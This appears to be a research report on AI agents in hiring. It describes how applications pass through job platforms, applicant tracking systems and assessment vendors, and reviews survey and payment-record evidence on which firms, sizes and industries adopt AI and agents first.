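# Which organisations adopt AI agents first, and what that means for control of hiring

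## How hiring is organised, and what it means to control it

Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* divides hiring into four stages: sourcing (attracting or assembling a pool of candidates), screening, interviewing and selection. Large employers seldom do all of this alone. Intermediaries between worker and employer do much of the work. They include job platforms, sellers of hiring software, staffing firms, recruitment outsourcers and public employment services.

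Since 2024 some of these organisations have begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a task by themselves. In hiring, an agent may find candidates, message them, interview them and rank them. Large firms and the companies that sell hiring software have adopted agents sooner than small employers. Who does what in an ordinary application affects both whether this early start brings lasting power over who gets hired and who must answer when software rejects an applicant.

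### One application, from advertisement to hire

When a retail chain needs a payroll administrator, for example, the hiring manager acts first. This is the head of payroll, who defines the job's duties and will supervise whoever gets it. *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026) treats this job design as a separate stage, before sourcing. The study interviewed 22 US recruiters who use generative AI. One director of recruitment described how Google's Gemini transcribes the conversation with the hiring manager and sorts it into themes, which his team uses to generate interview questions and scoring rubrics. The stage produces a job description and perhaps a transcript, and every later tool applies the requirements that people, or Gemini, wrote at this point.

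The chain then advertises the post on a job platform, which determines which vacancies a worker sees and which workers an employer sees. *Help Wanted* (Rieke and Bogen, 2018) described how LinkedIn, at the time, ordered recruiters' search results by each person's "likelihood of being hired". The signals included whether the person was open to moving, followed the employer's page and was likely to answer a recruiter's message. Few recruiters reach the ninth page of such a list, so the people on it can be passed over without anyone rejecting them. The platform keeps profiles, searches, clicks, messages and replies, but it has no data on how well the eventual hire does the job. According to *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (2025), this is why LinkedIn trains its recommendations on recruiters' choices.

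An applicant who follows the advertisement usually applies through the employer's applicant tracking system (ATS), the software in which an employer receives, stores, sorts and rejects job applications. For *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 very large US employers in 2020 and 2021 and recorded each step. Nearly all the forms asked about the right to work and available hours, but the researchers could not tell from outside which answers led to automatic rejection. The employer decides this when it configures the system. It can also replace the ATS seller's standard features with those of other vendors, so two employers with the same ATS may treat the same application differently. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* analyses ATS data from eight US technology companies, which contain each candidate's attributes and résumé, the job posting, and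 the outcome at every stage from screening to offer.

Some employers add a test from an assessment vendor. Rieke and Bogen examined one such vendor, Pymetrics, which asked an employer's current staff to play short online games and looked for the traits that set the top performers apart. It then scored applicants by how closely they resembled the top performers, and those below the employer's threshold were automatically rejected for that role. The employer decides who counts as a top performer, while the vendor decides what the games measure and how play becomes a score. The vendor also holds the model, and may hold models for many employers at once. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, start from the observation that many employers rely on the same few vendors.

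A recruiter reads the remaining applications and draws up a shortlist. In the firms that *Better Together* (2025) describes, recruiters work without a fixed rule or scoring rubric, and the length of the list depends on how many interview slots are free. The hiring manager interviews the people on the list and passes or fails them. Scorecards and notes record these last steps, and software increasingly produces them. One recruiter told Surati and colleagues that he puts an AI summary of each interview in the file for the hiring manager, and that it is "very uncommon" for anyone to go back to the transcript.

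Screening, the decision about which applicants go forward, therefore runs through the ATS, the test and the recruiter. Rieke and Bogen concluded that predictive tools rarely make a positive hiring decision but often automate rejections, mostly early on. An applicant rejected by a knockout question may never have been seen by a person. The final decision covers only the applicants still in the running, which limits the common reassurance that recruiters remain responsible for it. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), for example, describes AI screening as support for recruiters, who keep that responsibility.

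### Keyword filters, scoring models and agents

The payroll vacancy also shows what is new about agents. With a keyword filter, the recruiter writes the conditions and the software applies them literally. The applicant must tick "yes" for the right to work, and the résumé must contain the word "payroll", so someone who wrote "salary administration" is filtered out. The rule is crude, but anyone with access to the settings can read it.

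A scoring model uses patterns in past data instead of a written rule. Ideal, a product that Rieke and Bogen studied, extracted the text of each résumé, compared it with the job's requirements and graded the applicant from A to D based on that employer's earlier screening decisions. It could recognise the salary administrator, but it could equally reproduce any prejudice in those earlier decisions, and the reason for a C is harder to identify than a missing keyword. Both kinds of software only sort people who have already applied, using requirements that someone has already set.

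LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant, a widely sold agent for recruiters, does more of the job. According to ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, a summary of posts by LinkedIn's engineers, one component breaks the recruiter's request into a plan and another carries the plan out step by step. For the payroll post, the agent would:

1. ask the recruiter for the title, location and seniority, fill gaps from LinkedIn's own labour-market data and propose a list of qualifications, which the recruiter must approve;
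2. write its own search queries, run them over more than a billion profiles and rewrite them in the light of which results turn out to fit;
3. read the profiles and résumés it finds and cite evidence for and against each person on each qualification;
4. draft messages to the people the recruiter picks, answer their questions and schedule a call;
5. watch which candidates the recruiter favours and suggest changes to the qualifications, again subject to approval.

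Writing the job specification matters as much as searching for candidates. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) notes that earlier tools rank people against a finished specification, whereas an agent can help to write one. For one request, the paper's own agent, which interviews the recruiter before it searches, found 46 people. A general web agent found five, none of whom were among the 46. A single request proves little about either system's quality, but it shows that two agents given the same brief can present an employer with entirely different people.

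There is no standard definition of an AI agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) require an agent to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal through several steps (in practice at least three unprompted uses of a tool), change something in its environment, and cope with vague instructions. A keyword filter meets at most the first of these requirements. A chatbot that asks applicants questions comes closer, but it follows a script. Products called agents also differ in how much they leave to people. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* grades agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. LinkedIn's engineers present the recruiter as an approver.

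Whether recruiters approve an agent's decisions or only watch it make them depends on their habits as much as on the tool's design. One recruiter whom Surati and colleagues interviewed uses an agent to screen applicants, and said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% it passed. She still felt in control, because the agent followed her instructions. Her case shows that a person can formally be the approver while leaving most of the judging to software. The study cannot show how common this is, because it is small and covers only US recruiters who already use these tools, several of whom withheld details under company policy.

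### Control over pay, access and rules

"Control of hiring" can mean at least three things, and an organisation may have one without the others.

The first is control over pay. Employer market power, which economists call monopsony, is an employer's ability to pay workers less than the value they add because they have few alternatives. For example, the only hospital in a remote district can hold down nurses' wages, even if it still takes applications on paper, because the nurses cannot easily work elsewhere. But it has no influence over whether employers in other districts see those nurses' applications.

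Gatekeeping power is the ability to decide which jobseekers employers see, on what criteria and under whose rules. Barcelona's public employment service, Barcelona Activa, has a good deal of this power, though it sets nobody's wages. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, followed its vacancies through seven stages, using some 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022. The employer sends in a vacancy with a salary range. An analyst at the agency turns the requirements into filters and keywords, searches a database of jobseekers, reviews the profiles that come back and picks a shortlist. The employer then interviews from that list, and does not see jobseekers whom the analyst's search misses.

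The agency lacks much of the third kind of control, which covers the rules, interfaces and records of hiring. Its analysts search on TalentClue, a commercial platform, and the vendor did not give the agency or the auditor its matching method, its ranking weights or any fairness tests it had run. TalentClue pays no wages and draws up no shortlists, but the agency's shortlists depend on a ranking that the agency cannot check. The kinds of control overlap somewhat, since ranking someone lower also affects access.

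Records can also be missing because nobody made them. In Barcelona, nobody logged the analysts' keywords, the system did not store who fell outside the search results, and analysts did not write down why they chose one candidate over another. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force but do not appear in the data, and without those records it is very hard to establish where in the process they were lost. US law has a similar gap earlier in hiring. Rieke and Bogen found it unclear whether people whom a sourcing tool considers and passes over count as "applicants" for record-keeping purposes. As agents do more of the searching, more people will be passed over in this way.

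Who holds the records also affects who may learn from them. UK data protection law separates the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from the processor, which uses it only on the controller's instructions. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, has audited AI recruitment vendors. Its report, *AI tools in recruitment* (2024), explains that a vendor becomes a controller if, for example, it uses data about one recruiter's candidates to improve a central model that it supplies to all recruiters. The auditors found several vendors that wrongly called themselves processors. They also found tools that had scraped millions of profiles from networking sites and social media into databases for recruiters, rarely with the candidates' knowledge.

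The three kinds of control can strengthen one another. Three of the 15 employers in *Essential Work* made applicants name their desired pay before revealing what the job paid. Controlling the application form gave these employers an advantage in wage bargaining.

### Three sorts of early adopter

The phrase "early adopter" is similarly ambiguous. It may refer to an employer that uses an agent or to an intermediary that builds one into its service. For example, Fortune's *No one can clearly define an AI agent* (2025) lists the employers Siemens, Verizon and SAP among the first customers of LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant. LinkedIn, an intermediary, piloted the agent in October 2024 and released it generally in September 2025. Workday (2026), which sells an ATS, now advertises agents that find past applicants when a post opens, grade candidates against its requirements and book interviews. The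 roles in the payroll example are beginning to merge, as the job platform now assesses applicants and the ATS seller looks for them. One organisation can also be both user and intermediary. Josh Bersin's *LinkedIn Enters AI Agent Race With LinkedIn Hiring Assistant* (2024) names AMS, which runs recruitment for other companies, as another early customer.

Both also depend on the company that supplies the underlying model. Microsoft owns LinkedIn and had invested billions in OpenAI, which gave LinkedIn's staff a look at ChatGPT before its public release, according to ERE Weekly's *Inside LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant Rollout*. Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the agents in their index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, though the index covers general-purpose agents and the finding may not apply exactly to hiring products. Hiring software relied on other companies'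 models before agents arrived. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) lists résumé screeners that use variants of BERT, a language model from Google. The dependence has limits, since nine of the 30 products in the index let the customer choose between model suppliers, and LinkedIn developed custom models for judging candidates because general ones were not both fast and accurate enough.

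Early adoption may therefore benefit someone other than the adopter. Siemens can be among the first to use Hiring Assistant without owning anything that a rival could not rent a year later. The agent's memory of each recruiter's searches and preferences builds up with use, but it sits on LinkedIn's systems. LinkedIn's engineers say that a customer's data never cross company boundaries and that the memory does not train AI models. If so, the memory makes it harder for Siemens to leave LinkedIn but does not directly improve the product for other customers.

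### From an early start to unchecked power

The fear that early adopters of agents will come to control hiring joins four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Some organisations adopt agents well before others, in real use and not only in trials.
2. They gain from it, for instance by hiring faster, more cheaply or better.
3. The gain lasts after others have adopted too.
4. The lasting gain gives them power over pay, access or rules that others cannot check.

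Each claim can be true while the next is false. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed had adopted early and reported only marginal gains in efficiency. On the third claim, ERE Weekly's writer noticed that many of Hiring Assistant's features resembled what competitors were already demonstrating, and thought the real difference was LinkedIn's scale. Competitors can easily copy features but not a network of more than a billion profiles, which LinkedIn had before it had an agent. A lasting lead may therefore come more from the network than from the early start.

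The fourth claim depends on who could do the checking. Rivals can offer an alternative, customers can leave, regulators can demand records and rejected applicants can sue, but regulators and applicants need evidence of what happened inside the system. The UK audits show that a regulator can achieve a lot when it has access. The vendors, which had agreed to the audits, accepted 97% of its 296 recommendations in full and the rest in part. The Barcelona agency could not get its supplier to explain the ranking, even as a paying customer.

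## Surveys and payment records: which firms adopt AI and agents first

The claim about timing has the most data of the four behind the fear of early adopters. Researchers have asked hundreds of thousands of firms whether they use AI, and banks and card companies can see who pays for it. Most of these data cover AI in general, not agents, and the headline figures vary widely. Two carefully run US surveys put the share of firms using AI in the last weeks of 2025 at 18% and 78%.

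### The Census Bureau's count

The largest source is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks. It samples about 1.2 million non-farm businesses with employees. The Bureau divides them into six panels, so each business receives the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. The main AI question is whether the business used AI in the last two weeks. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US research organisation, reports that use by that definition rose from 4.6% of firms at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025.

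The Bureau then widened the question to AI "in any of its business functions". The change matters for hiring because an employer that used AI only to sort job applications could correctly answer no to the old question but should answer yes to the new one. Reported use rose sharply after the change. In manufacturing, the rate more than doubled between the two series, rising by 7.5 percentage points, as Allen (2026) calculates in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff note. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

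Along with the new wording, the Bureau added a longer set of AI questions, the AI supplement, from November 2025 to February 2026. About 117,000 businesses answered. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing.

The response rate of around 10% is a bigger worry than the sample size. With 117,000 answers, random error is a fraction of a percentage point. But if the rate of AI use were 14% among the 90% of firms that did not answer, the true figure would be a little over 14%, and more answers from the same sort of firm would not reveal the mistake.

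Use has risen since. The national rate was 17.3% for 3 to 16 November 2025 and 24.6% for 21 September to 4 October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the rates by firm size from the release of 22 October, averaging six surveys at a time. That release was the last under the AI wording. On 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence" instead. Nobody yet knows whether the new term will change the answers.

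In Willison's chart, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI, as did 33.5% of those with 100 to 249 and 27.9% of those with 50 to 99. Rates differed little among smaller firms, at 23.8% for those with 20 to 49 staff, 22.1% for 10 to 19, 21.1% for 5 to 9 and 23.3% for one to four. Bonney and colleagues call this pattern J-shaped, but the upturn among the smallest firms is only about two points, and Willison's chart does not show survey error. Allen notes that under the old question, the smallest firms' rates were among the highest of any size group.

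Small firms joined the recent growth in AI use late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers December 2025 to May 2026, when use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. In the spring, fewer than 20% of firms with four or fewer employees used AI, compared with 37% of those with 250 or more. By October, use had risen in both groups, but the gap was still about 17 percentage points.

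Adoption varies more by industry than by firm size. In early May 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail. Allen's averages for the end of 2025 were about 33% in professional services and 8% in accommodation and food services, the fourth-largest employing sector in the US. Size adds to the effect of industry. Bonney and colleagues found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

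Payment records give a similar order. Ramp, which handles spending for businesses, counts a customer as an adopter in any month in which it pays for an AI product. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, reports that 55.9% of a sample of more than 85,000 US businesses were adopters in September 2026. Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of American firms, so this share is a poor guide to adoption across the economy, but the ranking is more useful. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, ranks information first and finance close behind, with construction and hospitality at the bottom. It also shows lower adoption among small firms than among medium-sized and large ones, though industry "matters much more than size".

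### Counting firms and counting workers

Bonney and colleagues report that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The first figure is firm-weighted, so it counts a corner shop and a hospital group once each. The second is employment-weighted, so it counts each in proportion to its staff.

Both figures can be true because American firms are mostly tiny and American workers mostly are not employed by tiny firms. Allen gives the share of firms and of employment in four size classes. Multiplying those shares by Willison's October rates shows what each class adds to the two national rates. (For firms with 1 to 49 staff, the rate is the plain average of the four smaller groups.)

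| Staff | Share of firms (%) | Share of employment (%) | Firms using AI (%) | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95 | 26.6 | 22.6 | 21.5 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 27.9 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5 | 9.7 | 33.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9 | 56.2 | 40.7 | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All | 100 | 100 | | about 23 | about 34 |

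Firms with 250 or more staff are 0.9% of firms but employ 56.2% of workers. They add less than half a percentage point to the firm-weighted rate of AI use and almost 23 points to the employment-weighted rate. The employment-weighted rate is the better guide for jobseekers because most jobs are at large employers, but it is only a rough guide to hiring, since a firm can use AI in marketing and not in recruitment.

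The example probably understates the lead of the very largest employers. According to Willison, around 30% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI in the winter of 2025–26, yet the employment-weighted rate for the whole economy was 32%. If AI use did not vary with headcount within each size class, the employment-weighted rate could not exceed the rate in the highest class. So within the size classes, and above all within the top one, employers with more staff must use AI more often.

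*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) cites research that put AI use at 3% of firms and 13% of workers in 2019, and at 5% of firms and 9% of workers in February 2024. The 2024 figures come from BTOS, but the 2019 ones come from a different survey. Between February 2024 and the winter of 2025–26, the gap between the firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates grew from 4 percentage points to 14, while the employment-weighted rate stayed at about 1.8 times the firm-weighted one. Large employers kept their relative lead during two years of fast growth, although the change of question makes the comparison less reliable.

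### Why executives report rates of 69% to 78%

Yotzov and colleagues also ran their own survey, putting the same questions to nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI: 78% in the US, 71% in the UK, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia. The US and UK panels are good because staff recruit the executives by telephone, confirm who they are and do not pay them, which keeps out the impostors who spoil many paid online surveys of managers. The panels' answers on sales and employment have also tracked the official statistics over ten years.

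Allen compared the US part of this survey with BTOS and thinks the most likely main cause of the difference is who is in each sample and how the researchers weight it. The executive survey reports an employment-weighted rate, and 27.4% of its sample comes from firms with 250 or more staff. BTOS reports a firm-weighted rate from a sample that looks much like the population of firms.

This explanation is right, but it seems to account for only part of the gap. Weighting by employment raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, according to a Census Bureau figure published a month after Allen's note. That closes 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys, so most of the difference must come from something else.

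Question wording may be one reason the executive survey finds more AI use than the Census survey. Executives choose from a list, and ticking any item makes the firm a user: data processing with machine learning, text generation with large language models, visual content creation, image processing, robotics, autonomous vehicles or "other". A list reminds people of things they might not otherwise think of as AI, such as a robot arm or a designer's image generator. The Census form has a single question about AI as a whole, and its few examples include machine learning and voice recognition but not robots or image generators. Allen suggests that people who remember the older, narrower Census question may still report only substantial use. The breadth of the executive survey's list also matters, since its US rate falls from 78% to 54% if only text generation with language models counts.

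Another possibility is that the person who fills in the Census form does not know whether the firm uses AI. In the last four surveys of 2025, 10% to 11% answered "do not know". Even if all their firms used AI, the firm-weighted rate would have stayed below 30%. But others may answer no without knowing what their colleagues do, and a comparison with workers' own answers suggests that this happens often. In the Real-Time Population Survey, about 35% of workers said in November 2025 that they had used generative AI for their job in the previous week. Bonney and colleagues found that firms reporting that their staff use AI for work tasks account for 41% of employment. For both figures to be right, around 86% of staff at those firms would have to be weekly users and nobody elsewhere could be, which is hard to believe. Allen doubts that unapproved use by staff still explains much, since executives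 report such high rates. But an executive and the employee who completes a government form may not be equally well informed.

Executives could also be overstating their firms' AI use. Allen points out that they may now feel pressure to report it as a sign of efficiency, though nobody has measured how much this affects their answers. The true US adoption rate for late 2025 probably lies between the Census figure and the executives' figure, and it depends heavily on how much use counts as adoption.

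Use at that time was light. The executives used AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and 28% did not use it at all. About nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years. The 69% rate therefore includes many firms for which AI had changed very little.

The two kinds of survey agree better on which firms are ahead. The UK data are the most detailed, and they show that larger, more productive and better-paying firms are more likely to use AI, while older firms and firms with older directors are less likely to. When Yotzov and colleagues put all these characteristics into one regression, with controls for industry, directors' age was among the predictors that held up best, and firm age was not. Young firms may therefore lead partly because younger people run them.

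### Agents

The best-known figures on agents by firm size come from the consultancy McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, meaning that use had gone beyond trials and pilots. That was up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the figure was 22%, essentially the same as the year before.

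If this is right, the gap in agent use between the largest organisations and the rest grew from about 6 percentage points to 18 in a year. The gap between large and small firms in general AI use has not grown nearly as fast. Cost does not seem to explain the widening gap in agent use. About one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI, and this share was broadly similar across organisation sizes.

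McKinsey's survey is not a count of all firms, as Benaich remarks. McKinsey collected 1,719 responses online from 97 countries between 4 May and 8 June 2026, and weighted them by each country's share of world GDP. The unit is the individual respondent, so two people from one company can both be in the sample. Respondents chose to take part, and range from chief executives to individual contributors. McKinsey also sells advice on AI, and people who answer its surveys are likely to be more interested in the subject than most. Nearly nine in ten report regular AI use in their organisation, far above any Census figure.

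The rise among large organisations is harder to dismiss than the level. The 2026 comparison includes 595 respondents from organisations above the $1 billion line and 1,035 from below it. If the sample were random, the margin of error on the 40% would be about four points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a 13-point rise. Tinkoff and colleagues consider the two years' samples similar enough to compare. But only 552 people answered in both years, so some of the change may reflect who took part.

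The survey's "smaller" group includes both firms of ten people and organisations with $900 million in revenue and several thousand staff. The flat 22% could therefore hide a rise among mid-sized companies and a fall among tiny ones, or the reverse. The figure can't be used to tell how far behind a local builder or care home is.

The claim that large firms lead in adopting agents rests on one survey, McKinsey's, and an independent check is hard to find. The Census Bureau's main question includes "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, but a firm with a customer-service chatbot and a firm with an autonomous agent would both answer yes. The executives' list has no entry for agents. Ramp's records show payments to AI companies, but not whether the buyer runs an agent or a chatbot. FRED Blog's finding that AI is spreading fastest among large and medium-sized companies is consistent with McKinsey's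 survey, but it covers AI as a whole.

The industries that lead in using agents are largely those that lead in using AI generally. Respondents from technology companies report the most agent use, especially in software engineering. Across all industries, respondents most often report scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. Those in consumer goods and retail most often mention marketing and sales, while manufacturers most often mention supply chains and production. A large company that says it is scaling agents is therefore more likely to be using them to write code than to recruit.

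### Small and young firms

Bank records provide the strongest evidence that small firms are not simply lagging in AI adoption. *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (Wheat, Mac and Passalacqua, 2026) tracked payments to more than 500 AI services by 4.6 million small businesses with accounts at the US bank Chase from 2019 to 2025. It counts a business as an adopter if it has ever paid for one of these services. By December 2025, 17.7% had, close to the Census rate at the time.

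New businesses are far more likely than they used to be to pay for AI from the start. Of those founded in 2019, 1.2% were paying for an AI service when they began operating, compared with 6.5% of those founded in 2025. The 2025 group took about six months to reach 10% adoption, while the 2019 group took 77 months.

Most of that difference comes from when ChatGPT was released, rather than from young firms being much quicker to adopt. A firm founded in 2019 had to wait more than three years for it. Counting from the middle of each founding year, the 2019 group reached 10% towards the end of 2025. The groups founded in 2020, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024 took 62, 51, 37, 23 and 15 months, so they all reached 10% between about June and the end of 2025. The 2025 group did so at roughly the turn of the year. Since businesses of every age reached 10% at about the same time, it is fair to conclude that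 a start-up now catches up with older small firms within months and that being new is no handicap.

Having staff makes more difference than revenue. Among businesses with annual revenue under $250,000, 27.6% of those with employees had adopted AI, compared with 14.3% of those without. These small employers were also about two percentage points ahead of employers with higher revenue. Wheat and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from having someone with the time and skill to set the tools up, since a sole trader already does every other job in the business.

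In 2025, about 63% of the small businesses that paid for AI spent no more than $40 a month. Businesses that first paid in 2024 started at a median of $20 a month and had reached $29 by 2025, while those that began in 2019 went from about $50 to roughly $90. Twenty or thirty dollars a month is enough for one person's chatbot subscription but not for an agent that works through an employer's job applications. The gap between small and large firms has therefore narrowed more in adoption rates than in use of AI.

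The gap between large and small firms looks much wider in job advertisements. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job platform Indeed, counts a firm as an adopter if at least one of its advertisements in a given period mentions AI. By this measure, 49.9% of the 1% of firms with the most postings were adopters in 2025, compared with 1.3% of the third with the fewest. Almost 90% of all AI-related postings came from 1% of firms. The rate in the third with the fewest postings had risen from only 0.3% in 2018, a faster proportional increase than in the third with the most.

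The method itself creates part of this gap. If every job advertisement had the same 1% chance of mentioning AI, a firm that posted one job would count as an adopter 1% of the time, and a firm that posted 70 would count about half the time, even though both were equally keen on AI. Allen says surveys have a similar problem, because a company with thousands of staff is more likely to have somebody who uses AI, even if it matters less to the business. An advertisement that mentions AI may also describe a product that the firm sells. The Indeed figures are better evidence of where the specialised AI jobs are than of which firms use AI.

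Wheat and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, of small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. It found that 39% of the firms had integrated AI into their operations, compared with 51% of the more digitally mature ones. As in the UK, firms that were already better equipped adopted AI first.

The OECD researchers also noticed that small firms get AI by buying AI services or through platforms they already use. Payment records miss the second route. FRED Blog and Wheat and colleagues both warn that their data leave out AI features built into other software. Surveys can also miss these features if the person answering does not think of a familiar program as AI.

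This omission could be large in hiring. A dental practice with four staff may pay for no AI service and believe it uses none. When it needs a receptionist, it advertises on a job platform, and the platform's model ranks the candidates. The practice counts as a non-adopter in all of these sources, even though an algorithm has influenced whom it will interview.

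## Surveys of recruitment departments: who uses AI to hire

A firm can use AI every day and still hire exactly as it did before. The U.S. Census Bureau's AI supplement covered 15 business functions, including human resources (HR). Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI used it most often in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). HR was not in the top three, so at most 41% of these firms used AI there. Since 18% of all firms used AI, at most about 7% used it in HR, which includes payroll and training as well as recruitment.

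This ceiling is firm-weighted, and most American firms seldom hire. Surveys of HR staff say more about employers that have a recruitment department.

### What HR departments report

SHRM, a US association of HR professionals, surveyed its research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In 39% of respondents' organisations, the HR department used AI. Another 7% planned to start in 2026, 23% used AI elsewhere but not in HR, and 31% had no plans to use it at all. So more than a third of the organisations that already used AI did not use it in HR.

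Recruiting was the most common use of AI within HR, at 27% of organisations, ahead of HR technology (21%) and staff training (17%). SHRM did not weight the answers, so these are shares of its sample and not estimates for American employers. SHRM also gives two sample sizes, 1,908 in the main text and 1,722 in the method note, without explaining the difference.

HR departments used AI in 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 staff, 35% of those with 100 to 499, and 33% of those with fewer than 100. The 33% is probably too high for small employers in general, because all the survey respondents work in HR and most small firms have no HR staff. The real gap between the largest and smallest employers is therefore likely to be wider than 27 points.

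In *The Real Impact of AI in HR* (House, 2026), SHRM analyst Kenny Pyle says organisations start using AI "where the volume is highest and the friction is most obvious". In HR that usually means recruiting, and an employer with thousands of applications gains more from sorting them with AI than one with a few. In organisations without AI, respondents most often blamed a lack of awareness of what AI can do (67%), while 38% mentioned a lack of resources.

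SHRM also asked about 138 specific uses of AI across 16 areas of HR. Seven of the ten most common were in recruiting, and most were routine:

- résumé parsing, which copies names, employers and dates from a résumé into the fields of a database;
- interview scheduling;
- job-ad programming, which automates the placing of advertisements;
- writing job postings;
- résumé screening and matching candidates to jobs.

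Only the last of these involves judging applicants directly. Parsing can still affect who gets through, because a filter for five years' experience will reject a qualified person if the parser misreads a date. Few organisations would likely notice, since 56% said they do not formally measure whether their AI investments succeed.

HR had no part in the overall AI strategy at 52% of the organisations surveyed. Respondents mostly named IT, legal teams or cross-departmental groups as leading the introduction of AI, so a recruiter may be using a tool that another department chose.

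### Agents in HR

SHRM's figures cover all kinds of AI. The best available figure for agents comes from the McKinsey survey, in which 7% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in HR. Tinkoff and colleagues asked this only of people whose organisations regularly used AI in HR, then recalculated the answers as a share of the whole sample. HR ranked seventh of 11 functions, well behind IT at 12%.

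The HR and strategy rows of the exhibit need some care, because McKinsey left an editing note about a late change to them in the published version. *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, from the Australian trade publication IDM, gives the figures as 7% for HR and 5% for strategy. Another exhibit in McKinsey's report supports this by separating 92 "high performers", who credit AI with a sizeable share of profits, from 1,429 other respondents. In HR, 16% of the high performers and 6% of the others were scaling agents, a weighted average of about 7%. The same calculation gives about 5% for strategy.

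Even 7% overstates the use of agents to hire. It would include an agent that answers employees' questions about holiday entitlement, and McKinsey's respondents report far more AI use than firms in the Census data. But it leaves out organisations that were only testing a recruiting agent, and it does not show how much of the total comes from very large employers.

### Germany and the public sector

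*AI-Augmented Human Resource Management* (Kalff and Simbeck, 2026) surveyed 410 HR managers in Germany in February 2025. Just over 20% said their department used no AI tools. The most common uses included semi-automated candidate screening, workforce planning and writing job advertisements.

The German rate is about twice SHRM's, although the German survey took place ten months earlier and executives report less AI use in Germany than in the US. The gap probably comes from the survey questions rather than a German lead of that size. Asking managers which of a list of HR activities AI supports probably picks up more uses than asking whether the department has adopted AI, much as a list raised the executives' figures.

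Of the 410 managers, 183 (45%) also reported using AI tools informally, whatever their employer's policy. Interviews for the same study suggested that staff use these tools on their own devices even where the employer forbids it. A recruiter who pastes résumés into a personal chatbot account is using AI to hire, but the employer has no record of it. Agents are less likely to spread this way. Kalff and Simbeck point out that tools needing company data require an official rollout, and German law gives works councils, which represent employees, a say over any technology that can monitor staff.

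Evidence on public employers is thin. Kalff and Simbeck, reviewing earlier research, conclude that public organisations use less AI in HR than large private companies do, because of tight resources, bureaucracy and a lack of expertise. Much of that research is several years old. The Census survey covers businesses, not government bodies, and McKinsey's breakdown of agents by industry has no entry for the public sector. A public body might also struggle to say whether it uses AI. Barcelona's employment service, for example, searches for candidates on a commercial platform without knowing how the platform ranks them, so it could reasonably answer yes or no.

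### Where the figures of 73% and 90% come from

The press quotes much higher figures. One of the most quoted comes from MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut*, which reports that 73% of employers use AI in hiring decisions. The company surveyed 1,000 US HR employees in March 2026 through Pollfish, an online polling service. It describes the sample as nationally representative but gives no breakdown by employer size. It also does not publish the questions, so "using AI in hiring decisions" could mean anything from drafting an advertisement to choosing whom to interview.

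*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (Stephany, Teutloff and Leone, 2026) reports a more careful survey of 1,725 people with hiring experience, nearly all in the UK and US, recruited through the online platform Prolific. Asked how often they used AI tools for HR purposes, about 36% said weekly or daily, 18% monthly, another 18% less than once a month, and 26% never. The share of users is therefore 36% if only weekly or daily use counts, or 73% if any use does. The match with MyPerfectResume's figure may be a coincidence, but it shows that 73% need not mean regular use.

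Hirevue's *2026 AI in Hiring Report* (2026) found that 77% of HR teams use AI weekly or daily, more than double Stephany and colleagues' rate. Hirevue, which sells hiring software, surveyed over 3,100 hiring managers worldwide. Even among SHRM's respondents whose organisations had already introduced AI, only 55% used it at least weekly.

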